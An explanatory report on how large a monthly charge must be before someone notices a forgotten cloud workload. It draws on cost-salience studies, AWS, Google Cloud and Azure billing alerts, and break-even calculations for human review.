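# The monthly cost at which unattended cloud workloads and AI agents get noticed

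## Unattended workloads, their bills, and what cost salience means

Cloud customers rent computers, storage and software from a provider over the internet. A customer can start a server in a few minutes and pays for it until someone shuts it down, whether or not anyone uses it. An unattended workload is a computing resource or program that keeps running and incurring charges although nobody uses or supervises it. Servers and disks are familiar examples. A newer one is the persistent agent, a language-model program that stays on and acts on a schedule without a person prompting it. The monthly bill is one of the few regular signs that such a workload exists, so it matters how large the charge must be before somebody investigates.

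Suppose a software team rents a server to test a website before launch. The project ends in March, the team moves on to other work, and the engineer who started the server changes jobs in May, but the server stays on. At an illustrative price of 4 cents an hour, it costs $29.20 in an average month of 730 hours. This is its run rate, the monthly cost of a workload if it continues unchanged. After a year the team has paid about $350, but no monthly invoice shows more than $30 for the server.

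### Why the charges continue

Cloud providers charge in several ways. A server costs money for every hour or second it is on, even when idle. Storage is billed by the gigabyte for as long as the customer keeps the data. Many other services charge per request, so a program costs almost nothing unless someone or some scheduled job calls it. The test server incurs both hourly and storage charges, and switching it off ends only the hourly ones.

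Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a checklist of such surprises, *Understanding unexpected charges*. Stopping a server lets the customer restart it later, but they may keep paying for its storage. Terminating it deletes it permanently, usually along with its disks, but a customer can configure a server to keep its disk. Deleting a disk does not delete its snapshots, which are backup copies. A fixed internet address that was attached to the server also stays allocated to the account, and AWS charges for it until someone releases it.

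Forgotten backups can cost less than a dollar a month. AWS gives the example of a disk with 10 GiB of data and two snapshots, the second of which stores only the 4 GiB that changed after the first. At 5 cents per gigabyte per month, the two snapshots cost 2.31 cents a day, or about 70 cents a month. If the customer deletes the older, apparently larger snapshot, the cost falls only to 1.65 cents a day, because the newer one still needs 6 GiB of the older one's data. So an engineer who terminates the test server but forgets two backups of this size cuts the monthly cost from $29.20 to 70 cents, and deleting the older backup still leaves 50 cents. Nobody is likely to notice a charge that small, and it can continue for as long as the account exists.

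Some services restart resources that a user has shut down. Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web applications, relaunches whatever a user stops because it is designed to keep the application's resources running. To prevent this, the user has to terminate the whole environment first. OpsWorks, a configuration tool, treats a terminated server as a failed one and restarts it. Load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, keep a minimum number of them running. In each case, the engineer may have shut down the server from the wrong screen and would have good reason to believe that it would stay off.

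The checklist also covers charges that continue after the customer loses access to what causes them. A customer who disables an AWS Region (a group of data centres) with resources still in it keeps paying for them but cannot reach them without enabling the Region again. Closing an account does not end reserved capacity, fixed-term savings plans or software subscriptions bought through the AWS marketplace. Charges can also begin without any action by the customer, because on the paid version of the free tier, normal pricing starts after six months or when the credits run out, and the account stays open. A test server that was free for its first months could therefore start costing $29.20 long after everyone had stopped thinking about it.

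### Three studies of cost salience

Whether anyone reacts to a charge depends on its cost salience, which is how likely the person who could act on it is to see and consider it. Economists have studied salience mainly in shops, on toll roads and in household utility bills.

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment in a Californian supermarket whose shelf prices left out the 7.375 percent sales tax, which was added only at the register. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers put a second tag under the prices of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the total with tax. Weekly sales per category of the tagged goods fell by 1.30 units, although the amount customers paid per item had not changed. Sales of untagged toiletries in the same store rose by 0.84 units, so the tagged goods fell by 2.14 units relative to them. In two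 comparison stores without the new tags, the same goods rose by 0.06 units relative to the toiletries. The tags therefore reduced weekly sales by 2.20 units per category from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent.

For these goods, a 1 percent rise in the posted price cut sales by about 1.59 percent, so a posted rise of 7.375 percent would have cut them by 11.7 percent. The tags cut sales by 7.6 percent, about 65 percent of that amount, so shoppers without the tags were reacting to the tax about 35 percent as strongly as to a shelf price. They knew about the tax but did not think of it while shopping. Of 91 customers surveyed at the same store, three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer correctly said whether a product was taxable for seven products out of eight.

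The experiment provides limited evidence because it covered only one store for three weeks, and the sudden appearance of 750 tags may have put some customers off. A permutation test comparing the fall in sales with thousands of placebo experiments in the same data gave a p-value of 0.07 for quantity and 0.04 for revenue. Chetty and colleagues therefore added a second test, using beer consumption in American states from 1970 to 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax but not sales tax. On average across their estimates, a 1 percent price rise through excise tax cut consumption by 0.84 percent, while the same rise through sales tax cut it by 0.03 percent. The difference persisted over three years, so slow learning alone does not explain it.

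Electronic payment seems to have a similar effect to leaving the tax off the price tag. In *E-ZTAX*, Finkelstein (2009) used toll histories averaging about 50 years for 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels to study the switch from cash to electronic payment. Once electronic payment reached its usual share of about 60 percent, tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than she estimates they would have been under cash collection. Driving also became less responsive to the toll.

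Her survey evidence is more directly relevant to forgotten bills. Among 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike, 62 percent of those paying electronically answered "I don't know" when asked what the toll had been, compared with 2 percent of those paying cash. When pressed for a guess, 85 percent of the electronic payers and 31 percent of the cash payers got it wrong. In a separate telephone survey of regular users of the Hudson River crossings, the figures were 83 and 40 percent. Drivers choose how they pay, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but adjusting for age, education, local income and the value of the car hardly changed the gap in the Massachusetts survey. The electronic payers who guessed wrong tended to guess too high. Low salience made them less sure of the price without making them think it was lower, and an account holder who has lost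 track of a cloud bill may not think it is low either.

Of the three, Sexton's *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (2015) covers the situation closest to a cloud account. Enrolment in automatic payment raised residential electricity consumption by 4.0 percent and commercial consumption by as much as 8.1 percent. Low-income customers on plans that spread the year's cost into smoother monthly bills used 6.7 percent more. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), the data covered more than 14 million monthly residential records and 3 million commercial ones from one South Carolina utility between 1994 and 2010. Sexton compared enrolled customers' use, before and after they enrolled, with that of customers who did not enrol.

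Later studies disagree about this result. Lott (2017), in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation*, used a similar design on household water in Reno, Nevada, and found a smaller effect of the same kind, 2 to 3 percent for automatic payment and 1 percent for paperless bills. The effect did not vary significantly with property value, which is evidence against the idea that people enrol when they grow richer and use more water for that reason. *Consumer Payment Choice for Bill Payments* (2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta report based on a diary of consumer payments, found no evidence of the salience effect; bills paid automatically were lower on average. But households may well put their small, predictable bills on automatic payment first, so comparing bill sizes is a weaker test of a change in behaviour than comparing the same customers before and after they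 enrol. On balance, a modest effect looks real.

### What carries over to a cloud bill

The mechanism carries over quite well to cloud accounts, many of which charge a card automatically, so the holder never has to open the invoice. If the shoppers are a guide, an engineer can know that idle servers cost money and still not think of a particular one. It also seems unsafe to assume that businesses watch their bills more closely than households do, since the largest effect Sexton found was among commercial customers.

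The percentages in these three studies do not apply to unattended workloads. All three studies concern people who were still using what they paid for, and who used a little more or less of it as the price became harder or easier to see. The test server keeps running by default until someone shuts it down, without anyone deciding each month to use it. A 4 percent rise in electricity use therefore cannot be converted into a probability that somebody notices a $29.20 charge. Finkelstein's 20 to 40 percent is even less applicable, because it measures how toll-setting authorities behaved once drivers became less attentive, and one customer's inattention does not set cloud list prices.

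Inattention can also do less harm with a tax than with an unattended workload. Chetty and colleagues point out that ignoring a tax can be nearly harmless. A person who spends $1,000 on a good and overlooks a 10 percent tax on it loses only about $5 of value, assuming demand falls 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. The loss is small because the person buys slightly too much of something worth having. It grows with the square of the tax rate, so a 1 percent tax would cost the same buyer about 5 cents. The team gets nothing from the unattended test server, so it loses the whole $29.20 every month.

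### How a small charge escapes

Billing systems can alert account holders when spending passes a level they have set, but the charge for a $29.20 server may be too small to reach any of those levels.

It can also disappear into a larger line. If the team's company spends $4,000 a month on servers, the test server makes up 0.7 percent of the total, which may be less than the normal variation from month to month. The detail usually exists somewhere. In the AWS snapshot example, the daily usage report lists each snapshot with its cost and a "dev" label, but a manager who reads only the total for servers won't see those entries. What a bill shows and how it breaks down the total affect what people do about their costs. Lott's dissertation found that when a merger of two Reno water utilities put clearer price information on some customers' bills, those customers cut their use by more than 3 percent.

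Even if an accountant notices the $29.20 charge, they may leave it alone because they reckon that finding out what it is would take an hour of an engineer's time. That judgement is reasonable for one month's charge. It looks worse over three years, when the server will have cost about $1,050, but the accountant sees one invoice at a time.

Finally, the bill may not reach anyone who could act on it. The engineer who left in May may have been the only person receiving the invoices, or the card may belong to a department that never heard of the project. With AWS's billing transfer, one account receives another organisation's invoices and controls its cost data, so the people running the servers may have to ask someone else what the servers cost. Automatic payment may also teach people to ignore the sender altogether. Lott found that customers on automatic payment used a further 6 percent more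 water than others while the utility was asking for voluntary savings in a drought. He takes this as a sign that they had started to ignore its messages as well as its prices.

These failures need different fixes. A lower alert threshold would help with the first but not with an invoice sent to a departed employee's mailbox. A larger charge would help with the first three, because it would trigger the alert, stand out in the total and justify an hour of the engineer's time. It would do little about the mailbox problem, at least until a card payment failed.

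### Noticed and switched off

A charge may continue even after someone notices it. That person still has to trace the $29.20 to a server, confirm that nobody needs the server, get permission to delete it and delete it permanently, and any of these steps can fail. Only the former engineer knows what the server was for, and without that knowledge a cautious colleague may choose to pay the $29.20 rather than risk breaking something.

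Let *p* be the chance that somebody notices the server in a given month, and *s* the chance that noticing leads to its removal. The monthly chance of removal is then *p* × *s*, and if it stays constant, the server lasts 1/(*p* × *s*) months on average. With a 5 percent chance of notice and certain removal afterwards, the server lasts 20 months on average and costs $584. If noticing leads to removal only half the time, it lasts 40 months and costs $1,168. These probabilities are invented, but removal does depend on both, so a company that improves its alerts without changing *s* has addressed only one of the two factors.

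The claim to be tested is that cheap workloads persist and expensive ones prompt a review. This would mean that *p* rises with the run rate, and perhaps *s* does too, since a larger saving justifies more effort. The salience studies make this plausible but don't establish it, because they varied how visible a charge was and did not compare small forgotten charges with large ones. Evidence against the claim would be expensive workloads that ran for months without anyone asking about them, or cheap ones that people caught quickly because of the bill. If the claim holds, there should be at least a rough range of monthly cost below which a workload like the test server will probably be left alone.

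## Finding out which billing alerts a workload would set off

An account holder can estimate part of that range from the alerts on their own account. An alert threshold is the amount of unexpected spending at which a billing system sends a message. The account holder can usually use the threshold to work out the lowest run rate that would set off the alert, then compare that rate with the $29.20 a month that the forgotten test server costs.

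The first step is to list every budget and anomaly alert on the account, noting who receives each one, which part of the bill it covers, how long it takes to arrive and what it compares spending with. A budget compares spending with a sum somebody chose, while an anomaly detector uses a baseline calculated from past spending. A company with several AWS accounts has to check each one, because AWS shows cost monitors and their alerts only in the account that created them.

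The next step is to check that each address still works and belongs to somebody who could switch off a server. By default, AWS sends anomaly emails to the account's root email address, which may belong to whoever opened the account years ago.

### How AWS Cost Anomaly Detection works

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is a free service that learns a baseline for spending, flags departures from it, and then determines whether to send a message.

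The detector bases its baseline on the account's past costs, allowing for weekly and monthly patterns and natural growth. It cannot flag anything in a service new to the account until there have been 10 days of spending on that service.

The detector compares actual spending with expected spending about three times a day. Since November 2025, according to AWS (2025), it has compared the latest 24 hours with the same hours on previous days. Before that, it compared an incomplete day's costs with full daily totals, which slowed detection. The billing data can be up to 24 hours old. The cost impact is the difference between actual and expected spending. If a service's expected cost was $60 and its actual cost was $80, the impact is $20, or 33 percent. The impact adds up for as long as the anomaly lasts.

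The alert threshold applies only at the third stage, to the anomaly's total impact. An anomaly below the threshold still appears in the AWS console, but nobody receives an alert.

*What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at and what it's not* (Kodaka, 2026) shows the stages in a real account with a $20 threshold. On 9 March, private network connections in the Tokyo region began to cost an unexpected $4 to $5 a day. The detector flagged them during the following week, but the first email came on 16 March, when the total impact was $28.99. At that rate, the total should have passed $20 on the fourth or fifth day, so late billing data and the once-a-day email probably caused part of the delay.

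### The default rule and its wording

Since 27 March 2023, AWS has automatically switched the detector on for new users of Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing past costs. They get a monitor that checks each AWS service separately and a daily email listing up to 10 anomalies. By default, an anomaly triggers the email if it exceeds expected spending by more than $100 and by more than 40 percent. The automatic set-up covers standalone accounts and accounts that pay for an organisation, but not the organisation's member accounts. Customers who enabled Cost Explorer before that date have to create the monitor and the alert themselves.

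In its original announcement, AWS (2023) applied the $100 condition to "actual spend", but its current user guide applies dollar thresholds to the total cost impact. Suppose the detector expects a service to cost $80 and it costs $115. Actual spending is over $100 and 44 percent above expectation, so AWS would send an email under the 2023 wording. It would not send one under the current wording, because the impact is only $35. Kodaka's alert followed the total impact, as the current guide describes, and the calculation below also uses total impact.

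For the percentage condition, the AWS user guide defines the percentage as the difference between actual and expected spending. The AWS FAQ is less clear. It describes anomalies that "exceed 40%" of expected spending, which, read literally, would include a service costing half its usual amount.

An anomaly has to meet both conditions, and small ones often meet only one. In Classmethod's *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"* (2025), the detector flagged a monitoring service that had cost $5.80 against an expected $2.51. The excess was 131 percent but only $3.29, far too little to trigger the default email. Kodaka found flagged anomalies of 1 cent and 4 cents. At least in these accounts, the detector was very sensitive, and the threshold prevented emails about small anomalies.

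### The run rate that sets off the default alert

Suppose a new workload with a run rate of *R* dollars a month starts in a service that normally costs *B* dollars a month. The detector treats the extra spending as abnormal for *d* days, after which it becomes part of the baseline. In a 30-day month the workload adds *R*/30 dollars a day, so its total impact after *d* days is *Rd*/30. Expected spending over the same days is *Bd*/30. The two conditions become:

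- *Rd*/30 ≥ 100, so *R* ≥ 3,000/*d*
- (*Rd*/30) / (*Bd*/30) ≥ 0.4, so *R* ≥ 0.4*B*

Because both must hold, the workload needs a run rate of at least the larger of the two:

*R* ≥ max(3,000/*d*, 0.4*B*)

| Normal monthly cost of the service (*B*) | Run rate needed if *d* = 10 | Run rate needed if *d* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $300 | $100 |
| $2,000 | $800 | $800 |

In the $200 service, 40 percent is only $80, so the dollar condition is harder to meet, and the workload is easier to catch the longer it stays abnormal. In the $2,000 service, the percentage condition is harder to meet, and extra days make no difference. A $500 workload could stay abnormal there for a month, with a total impact of $500, without setting off an email, because it adds only 25 percent. The percentage condition becomes the harder one to meet once the service costs more than $750 a month if *d* is 10, or $250 if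 *d* is 30.

The test server costs 96 cents a day. Its cost would have to stay abnormal for about 104 days to reach $100, and the rest of the service could cost no more than $73 a month. In a company that spends $4,000 a month on servers, the percentage condition alone requires about $1,600.

Customers can change both numbers, and they can ask for an email when either condition holds. With *d* = 10, requiring only one condition would lower the required run rate from $300 to $80 in the smaller service and from $800 to $300 in the larger one. To catch the test server within 10 days, though, they would need a dollar threshold of about $9.60 and no percentage condition.

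Few account holders are likely to set a threshold that low, and AWS staff advise against it. Tunvall and Dubrowin, in *AWS Cost Management*, recommend a $100 threshold even for accounts that spend less than $50 a day. A developer running a few extra tests can cause a small increase, they reason, and emails about such increases would be noise. Tunvall is the product manager for the detector, so this is probably close to AWS's reason for the default.

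For large accounts, they suggest thresholds of $2,000 and 20 percent. The smallest account in their top tier spends $7,500 a day, or $225,000 in a 30-day month. If a monitor watches that account as a whole, a workload must cost $45,000 a month to meet the percentage condition, so a forgotten workload costing $40,000 a month would not set off an alert. A monitor that checks each service separately would be more sensitive because it would compare the workload with a smaller baseline.

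### How long a new cost stays abnormal

AWS gives no value for *d* in its user guide or FAQ, so 10 and 30 days are assumptions. The dollar condition would require $600 a month if the detector treated a new level of spending as normal after five days, but only $50 a month if it took 60 days.

In Kodaka's test, the extra cost stayed abnormal for at least eight days, from 9 March until Kodaka deleted the connections on 16 March. Daily alerts continued until 20 March. Kodaka concludes that the model had relearned the pattern and would eventually have accepted the connections as normal if they had stayed. That seems likely, but the alerts may have stopped because the cost had ended and the late billing data had caught up. The test therefore suggests that the model would take at least about eight days to accept a new cost as normal on that account, but it gives no maximum.

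The connections in this episode were a fairly expensive mistake, at $4 to $5 a day or $120 to $150 a month. Their total impact had reached $43.70 by 19 March, so the default $100 threshold would not have triggered an email. If Kodaka had left them on, they would have had to keep counting as an anomaly for about two more weeks to reach $100.

Microsoft is more specific about Azure. Its *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* says the detector forecasts each day's spending from the previous 60 days. Once a workload has run for 60 days, every day used in the forecast includes its spending, so *d* can hardly be much longer than 60 days on Azure. This doesn't establish *d* for AWS, but it makes 10 and 30 days reasonable values to try.

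The formula also assumes that the baseline stays flat for *d* days and then jumps. The baseline may instead rise gradually, making each day's impact smaller than the last. If it rose evenly over 20 days, the total impact would equal 10 days at the full amount, and a workload would have to cost $300 a month to meet the dollar condition.

Even a workload that meets both conditions may not set off an alert, because the detector has to flag it as an anomaly first. AWS rates an anomaly as more severe when past spending has been steady and less severe when it has been irregular. An extra $300 a month should therefore stand out in a service that always costs $200, but may not stand out in one that costs $100 one week and $900 the next. The formula gives the lowest run rate at which an email is possible, and the rate at which one is likely may be higher.

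### Workloads already in the baseline

No threshold, however low, would have produced a message about the test server, because its cost did not change when the team stopped using it. The server had been running for some time when the project ended in March, so its cost was already part of the baseline. Actual spending still equalled expected spending, so the impact was zero.

The detector can only flag a cost when it begins or changes. If it had flagged the server at the start, the engineer would have recognised the server, seen that the team needed it and rightly ignored the email. Kodaka lists steady waste, such as unused disks, among the things the service cannot find.

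A workload in a service that is new to the account may become part of the detector's baseline without setting off an alert. The detector cannot flag it during the first 10 days, and after that the service's cost history consists only of the workload itself. If its cost stayed level, there would be no anomaly to detect. A workload that costs $1,000 a month would cost about $333 in those first 10 days.

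Small workloads can also add up. If a team forgets one more $30 server every month, after a year it is paying $360 a month and has spent $2,340 in total, although the monthly cost never rose by more than $30 at a time. Kodaka expects the detector to miss such gradual growth. AWS wrote at launch that the service could detect continuous increases as well as sudden ones, so it may flag some of them. A flagged increase would still have to meet both conditions.

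Savings elsewhere can also hide a new cost. In an example from AWS, storage costs rise and server costs fall by the same amount. A monitor that tracks the account's total spending detects no change, but one that checks each service would flag the rise.

According to AWS's documentation, the detector excludes third-party products bought through the AWS marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models. A persistent agent that uses Claude through Bedrock could therefore multiply its model costs without setting off an anomaly alert. AWS tells customers to use a budget for those charges. The detector is also unavailable to accounts whose bills go to another organisation under billing transfer.

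### What a fixed budget can catch

A fixed budget alert doesn't depend on a baseline of past spending, so it can flag a workload that has been running for years. It goes off only if the account holder has created a budget and total spending exceeds it.

AWS's *Using a budget template (simplified)* describes two templates for ordinary spending. A zero-spend budget sends an alert once spending exceeds the free tier limits, and a monthly cost budget sends one when spending exceeds, or is forecast to exceed, a chosen amount. KodeKloud's *AWS Certified Developer*, a set of training notes, puts the monthly template's alerts at 85 and 100 percent of actual spending and 100 percent of forecast spending. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* lists alerts at 50, 90 and 100 percent of actual spending for a new budget. These alerts go to everyone with an administrator or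 user role on the billing account.

Whether a forgotten workload sets off an unusual alert depends on the gap between normal spending and the budget. Suppose the company that spends $4,000 a month on servers sets a $4,400 budget with Google's default alerts. Its normal spending triggers the 50 percent email around the middle of every month and the 90 percent email near the end. The test server makes the 90 percent email arrive about five hours earlier. Only the 100 percent email would be unusual, and a forgotten workload would have to add $400 a month to trigger it.

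The same server is easy to catch in an otherwise empty account. KodeKloud's demonstration uses a budget of $10 a month. At 96 cents a day, the server would reach 85 percent of that budget on the ninth day of each month and 100 percent on the eleventh. Whether a charge of $29.20 a month gets noticed depends on what else is on the account and how much room its owner has left in the budget.

Some budgets adjust to past spending and partly lose this advantage. On Google Cloud, a customer can set each month's budget to the previous month's spending. A new server might then set off an alert in its first month, but the second month's budget would include it. AWS (2026) describes a budget that grows by 5 percent a month. Starting from $4,000, it would reach about $7,180 after a year, which leaves room for many forgotten servers if normal spending grows more slowly.

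Free credits can also delay an alert. By default, Google Cloud subtracts discounts and promotional credits from spending before comparing it with the budget, so a workload paid for with credits adds nothing to that total until the credits run out.

### Anomaly alerts on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud also detects cost anomalies. Its *View and manage cost anomalies* explains that the system sets a dollar threshold and a percentage threshold from each customer's own usage, so there is no single default like AWS's $100. By default, billing administrators get an email for each anomaly. An account holder has to look up the current thresholds on the settings page, and they may change, since Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* describe thresholds that update every day.

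With a dollar threshold of *T* and a percentage threshold of *q*, the AWS formula becomes max(30*T*/*d*, *qB*). It applies to Google only if Google adds up an anomaly's impact across days. Google lists anomalies by date, and if it tests each day separately, *d* is 1. A workload would then have to cost $6,000 a month to set off an alert with a $200 threshold, the figure in Google's example.

On Azure, the detector compares the day's total for a whole subscription with its forecast and flags a total outside the expected range. It runs 36 hours after the day ends. A user has to create the alert. Azure emails only once per anomaly, whereas AWS keeps sending messages while the threshold is met. Azure also checks that the person who created the alert still has access before it sends the email. If the engineer who left in May had created the alert, it would stop working when the company closed their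 account, even if it had other recipients.

An example in Microsoft's guide shows that a higher cost can look normal once it has settled. A group of resources cost about $4.56 a day until the end of June 2021, when somebody replaced a network gateway with a larger one. The cost then rose to $30.22 a day, an increase of about $770 a month. The default chart for March 2022 shows no spike, and the user sees the rise only after opening the chart for the previous year.

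Notices from model providers also belong on the list. Google lets customers set a monthly spend cap on its Gemini API, through which programs call its models. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, billing administrators and project owners receive emails at 50, 80 and 100 percent of the cap, and customers cannot change those percentages. Customers who buy access directly from another provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, get a separate bill that the cloud alerts do not cover, so they need to check which notices that provider sends and who receives them.

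| Alert | What it compares spending with | Trigger | Who receives it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS anomaly detection | Baseline for each service | Over $100 and over 40% above expected | Root address | Up to 24 hours, then a daily email |
| AWS monthly budget template | Sum the customer chose | 85% and 100% actual, 100% forecast | Address the customer entered | 8–12 hours between updates |
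| Google Cloud budget | Sum the customer chose, or last period's spending | 50%, 90% and 100% actual | Billing administrators and users | Several hours for the first email |
| Google Cloud anomaly alert | Past spending of each project | Amount and percentage set from usage | Billing administrators | About a day |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Sum the customer chose for one service | 50%, 80% and 100% of estimated cost | Billing administrators and project owners | Faster than billing reports |
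| Azure anomaly alert | Forecast from the last 60 days | Total outside the expected range | People named in the alert | 36 hours after the day ends |

Azure customers can set budgets too, and should read the percentages from each budget.

### A £5 alert and a £11,550 bill

A budget alert with a low threshold can still arrive late. Lyahn Wang, a student, describes an extreme case in a post on Google's AI developer forum. As a birthday present for a partner, Wang used Google's Vertex AI service to train a language model on the couple's chat history to reply like Wang. Wang expected the job to cost $150 to $200, which the account's $300 of free credits would cover, and set a £5 budget alert as a precaution.

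The job ran for about four hours overnight. The next morning, Wang opened an email about a billing problem and found a £11,550 bill. The budget warning arrived several hours later. Google then reduced the bill to £2,887.72, a quarter of the original but still 16 months of Wang's disposable income. These details come from Wang, but they fit Google's documentation, which says that costs reach the billing system late and that alerts do not stop spending.

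If the cost built up evenly, the job was running at about £2,890 an hour and passed £5 in roughly six seconds. No threshold could have been low enough to help, because the billing data took hours to arrive. The delay hardly matters for a cheap workload, since a day's wait for news of the test server costs 96 cents. An account holder therefore needs to check whether the threshold is low enough for a cheap workload to trigger an alert, how much an expensive one could cost before the alert arrives, and whether the expensive one also has a hard cap, a spending limit that stops the service.

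Google has since shortened the delay for AI services. In *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) announced the spend caps together with anomaly alerts that use early cost estimates. Google expects these alerts to arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. At that delay, Wang's job would still have run up a bill of roughly £960 to £1,930 before the first alert.

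## Calculating the price at which a human review pays for itself

Someone who notices a charge may still leave it alone, because finding out what it is for also costs money. The accountant who noticed the $29.20 server estimated that an engineer would need an hour to trace it, and let it run. A short calculation shows when ignoring a charge is sensible.

Let *h* be the hours an investigation takes, *w* the hourly cost of the staff who do it, *q* the chance that nobody needs the workload, and *T* the number of months it would otherwise keep running. (In the alert formulas, *q* and *T* stood for other things.) The review costs *hw*. If the workload has a run rate of *R* dollars a month, switching it off saves *RT*, but only if nobody needs it, so the average saving is *qRT*. The review pays for itself when *qRT* is at least *hw*. Dividing both sides by *qT* gives the break-even review price:

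*p\** = *hw* / (*qT*)

Above this run rate, an investigation on average saves more than it costs. If the investigation takes two hours at $100 an hour, there is an even chance that nobody needs the workload, and the workload would otherwise run for another 12 months, then *p\** is 200 / (0.5 × 12), or about $33 a month. These inputs and those in the calculations below are illustrative, not measured.

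With these inputs, reviewing the test server costs $200 and saves $175.20 on average, a loss of about $25, so the accountant is right not to review it. Nobody in the company needs the server, but the accountant doesn't know that and has to assume a 50% chance that somebody does.

### What moves the break-even price

*T* is the hardest input to estimate. An accountant who compares the cost of the review with a single invoice is in effect setting *T* to 1, which raises *p\** to $400. If *T* is 36 months, *p\** falls to about $11. A workload with a 5 percent monthly chance of removal lasts 20 months on average, which gives a *p\** of $20 and makes the test server worth investigating. When a later review is less likely, *T* is longer and *p\** is lower, so a review now is worth more.

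The value of *q* depends on what the reviewer already knows. A server labelled "test" for a project that ended in March might have a *q* of 0.9, which lowers *p\** to about $19. An unlabelled server in a busy account might have a *q* of 0.1, which raises it to $167. The formula also assumes that the company deletes every workload that turns out to be unneeded. If it deletes only half of them, perhaps because nobody will approve deleting the rest, the average saving halves and *p\** doubles to $67.

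A review can also do damage. Suppose that 2 percent of reviews end with an engineer switching off something still in use, and that each such mistake costs $5,000 in lost business and repairs. That adds an expected loss of $100 to every review:

*p\** = (200 + 100) / (0.5 × 12) = $50

The engineer can reduce this loss by stopping a server for a few weeks before deleting it, and restarting it if somebody complains. If that cuts the cost of a mistake to $500, the expected loss is $10 and *p\** is $35.

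So far, the only benefit in the formula is a smaller bill. A forgotten program may also be a security risk or act on out-of-date instructions. If the expected harm is *x* dollars a month, the review prevents that too, and *p\** falls by *x*. With expected harm of $10 a month, *p\** would fall from $33 to $23, below the price of the test server.

Reviewing many workloads together changes *p\** the most. If an engineer works through a list at five minutes an item, each review costs $8.33, which gives a *p\** of about $1.40, ignoring the risk of switching off something in use. The test server costs 21 times that, but the two forgotten backups from the same project, at 70 cents a month, still fall below it.

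Five minutes is enough only if the list already shows who owns each item and when anyone last used it, so somebody has to prepare the list or have a tool that produces it. Four hours of preparation for a list of 100 items would add $4 an item and raise *p\** to about $2. The risk of a mistake matters more, since with the same expected loss of $100 per item, *p\** would be about $18. A five-minute check may well produce more mistakes than a two-hour one.

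| Case | Cost of one review | *p\** per month |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour investigation, 12 months | $200 | $33 |
| Same, counting one month only | $200 | $400 |
| Same, over 36 months | $200 | $11 |
| Same, with a 2% risk of a $5,000 mistake | $300 | $50 |
| Five-minute check in a sweep | $8.33 | $1.40 |
| Five-minute check with the same risk | $108.33 | $18 |

### How much reviewing large companies can do

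Many companies have FinOps staff, who manage cloud and technology spending and whose job includes finding such workloads. The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) covers 1,192 survey respondents, who represent more than $83 billion in annual cloud spending, or an average of about $70 million each. Of the responses, 47 percent came from organisations with at least 10,000 employees, 33 percent from those with 1,000 to 9,999, and 20 percent from smaller ones.

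The Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026) draws its sample from the foundation's own community. The foundation is a non-profit trade association, and the respondents therefore work mostly in places where managing cloud costs is already somebody's job. A company with no such person is probably less attentive to small charges than the survey suggests.

Even among these respondents, organisations that manage more than $100 million a year average only 8 to 10 practitioners and 3 to 10 contractors. If 1 percent of a $100 million bill goes on workloads the size of the test server, there are about 2,850 of them. Reviewing them all at two hours each would take about 5,700 hours, nearly a year's work for three people, and would cost $571,000 to save an average of $500,000. A sweep at five minutes each would take 238 hours and cost about $24,000.

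The central team may not be able to do either job alone. In 60 percent of the organisations that answered the question on structure, a small central team sets standards and provides tools, while engineers elsewhere make the changes. Another 21 percent have a central hub with staff in other departments. A FinOps analyst in one of these organisations can find the test server in the billing data, but may need an engineer from another team to spend the two hours on it.

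One practitioner said in the survey that their organisation had dealt with the "big rocks" of waste and now faced many smaller savings that took more effort to capture. The formula predicts this pattern. Large workloads cost well above *p\**, so people deal with them first, and the remaining ones save less money per hour of work.

One remark can show that the pattern exists in at least one organisation, but we can't tell how common it is because the FinOps Foundation doesn't say how many practitioners said something similar. We also can't tell how small the remaining savings are. Someone managing $100 million a year might consider a saving of $3,000 a month small, though it is a hundred times the cost of the test server. Nor does the remark mean that companies have stopped looking for savings, since reducing waste was still the most common current priority in the survey.

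Another practitioner gave a clearer example of people seeing a saving and not taking it. Their organisation had acted on 97 percent of its cost tool's recommendations and chose not to act on the other 3 percent for business reasons. Those reasons might include the cost of the work, but they might equally be contracts or a need for spare capacity.

### Spotify's price in engineers

Spotify built a tool that can show a rise in cloud spending as the number of engineers whose pay it would cover. Spotify's *New Cost Insights plugin* (2020) announced the tool's release as free software for Backstage, the portal Spotify's engineers use daily. In a sample screen with invented data, the cost of virtual machines doubles and the tool equates the increase to about one engineer. Spotify chose this comparison because it resonated with its own engineers.

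Backstage's *Cost Insights* bases its threshold on the average yearly cost of an engineer, which the company enters and which is $200,000 in the documentation's example. The tool compares spending in two periods and describes the difference as "Negligible" if it is less than half an engineer's cost for the period. At $200,000 a year, the cut-off is $8,333 for a month or $25,000 for a quarter. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, the same salary cost comes to $96 an hour, close to the $100 used above for *w*.

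By the break-even formula, with *q* at 0.5 and *T* at 12, a saving of $8,333 a month would justify a $50,000 investigation. That is 500 hours at $100 an hour, or about three months of one engineer's time. A cut-off that high might be right for redesigning a data pipeline, but it is far too high for asking whether anyone still needs a server. It would take 286 new test servers in one month to move the display off "Negligible".

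Like an anomaly detector, the comparison picks up only changes in cost, so it misses a workload that has cost $20,000 a month for two years. An engineer can still find the workload by checking the tool's breakdown of costs by product and resource.

Spotify deliberately limits the tool's nudges to guard against over-optimisation, where engineers spend time on savings when they could be building products. According to Spotify's *Managing Clouds from the Ground Up*, the company nudges only teams whose costs are growing faster than its business. Engineers then judge whether a saving is worth their time. This is the comparison in the break-even formula, though the tool does not calculate *q* or *T* for them.

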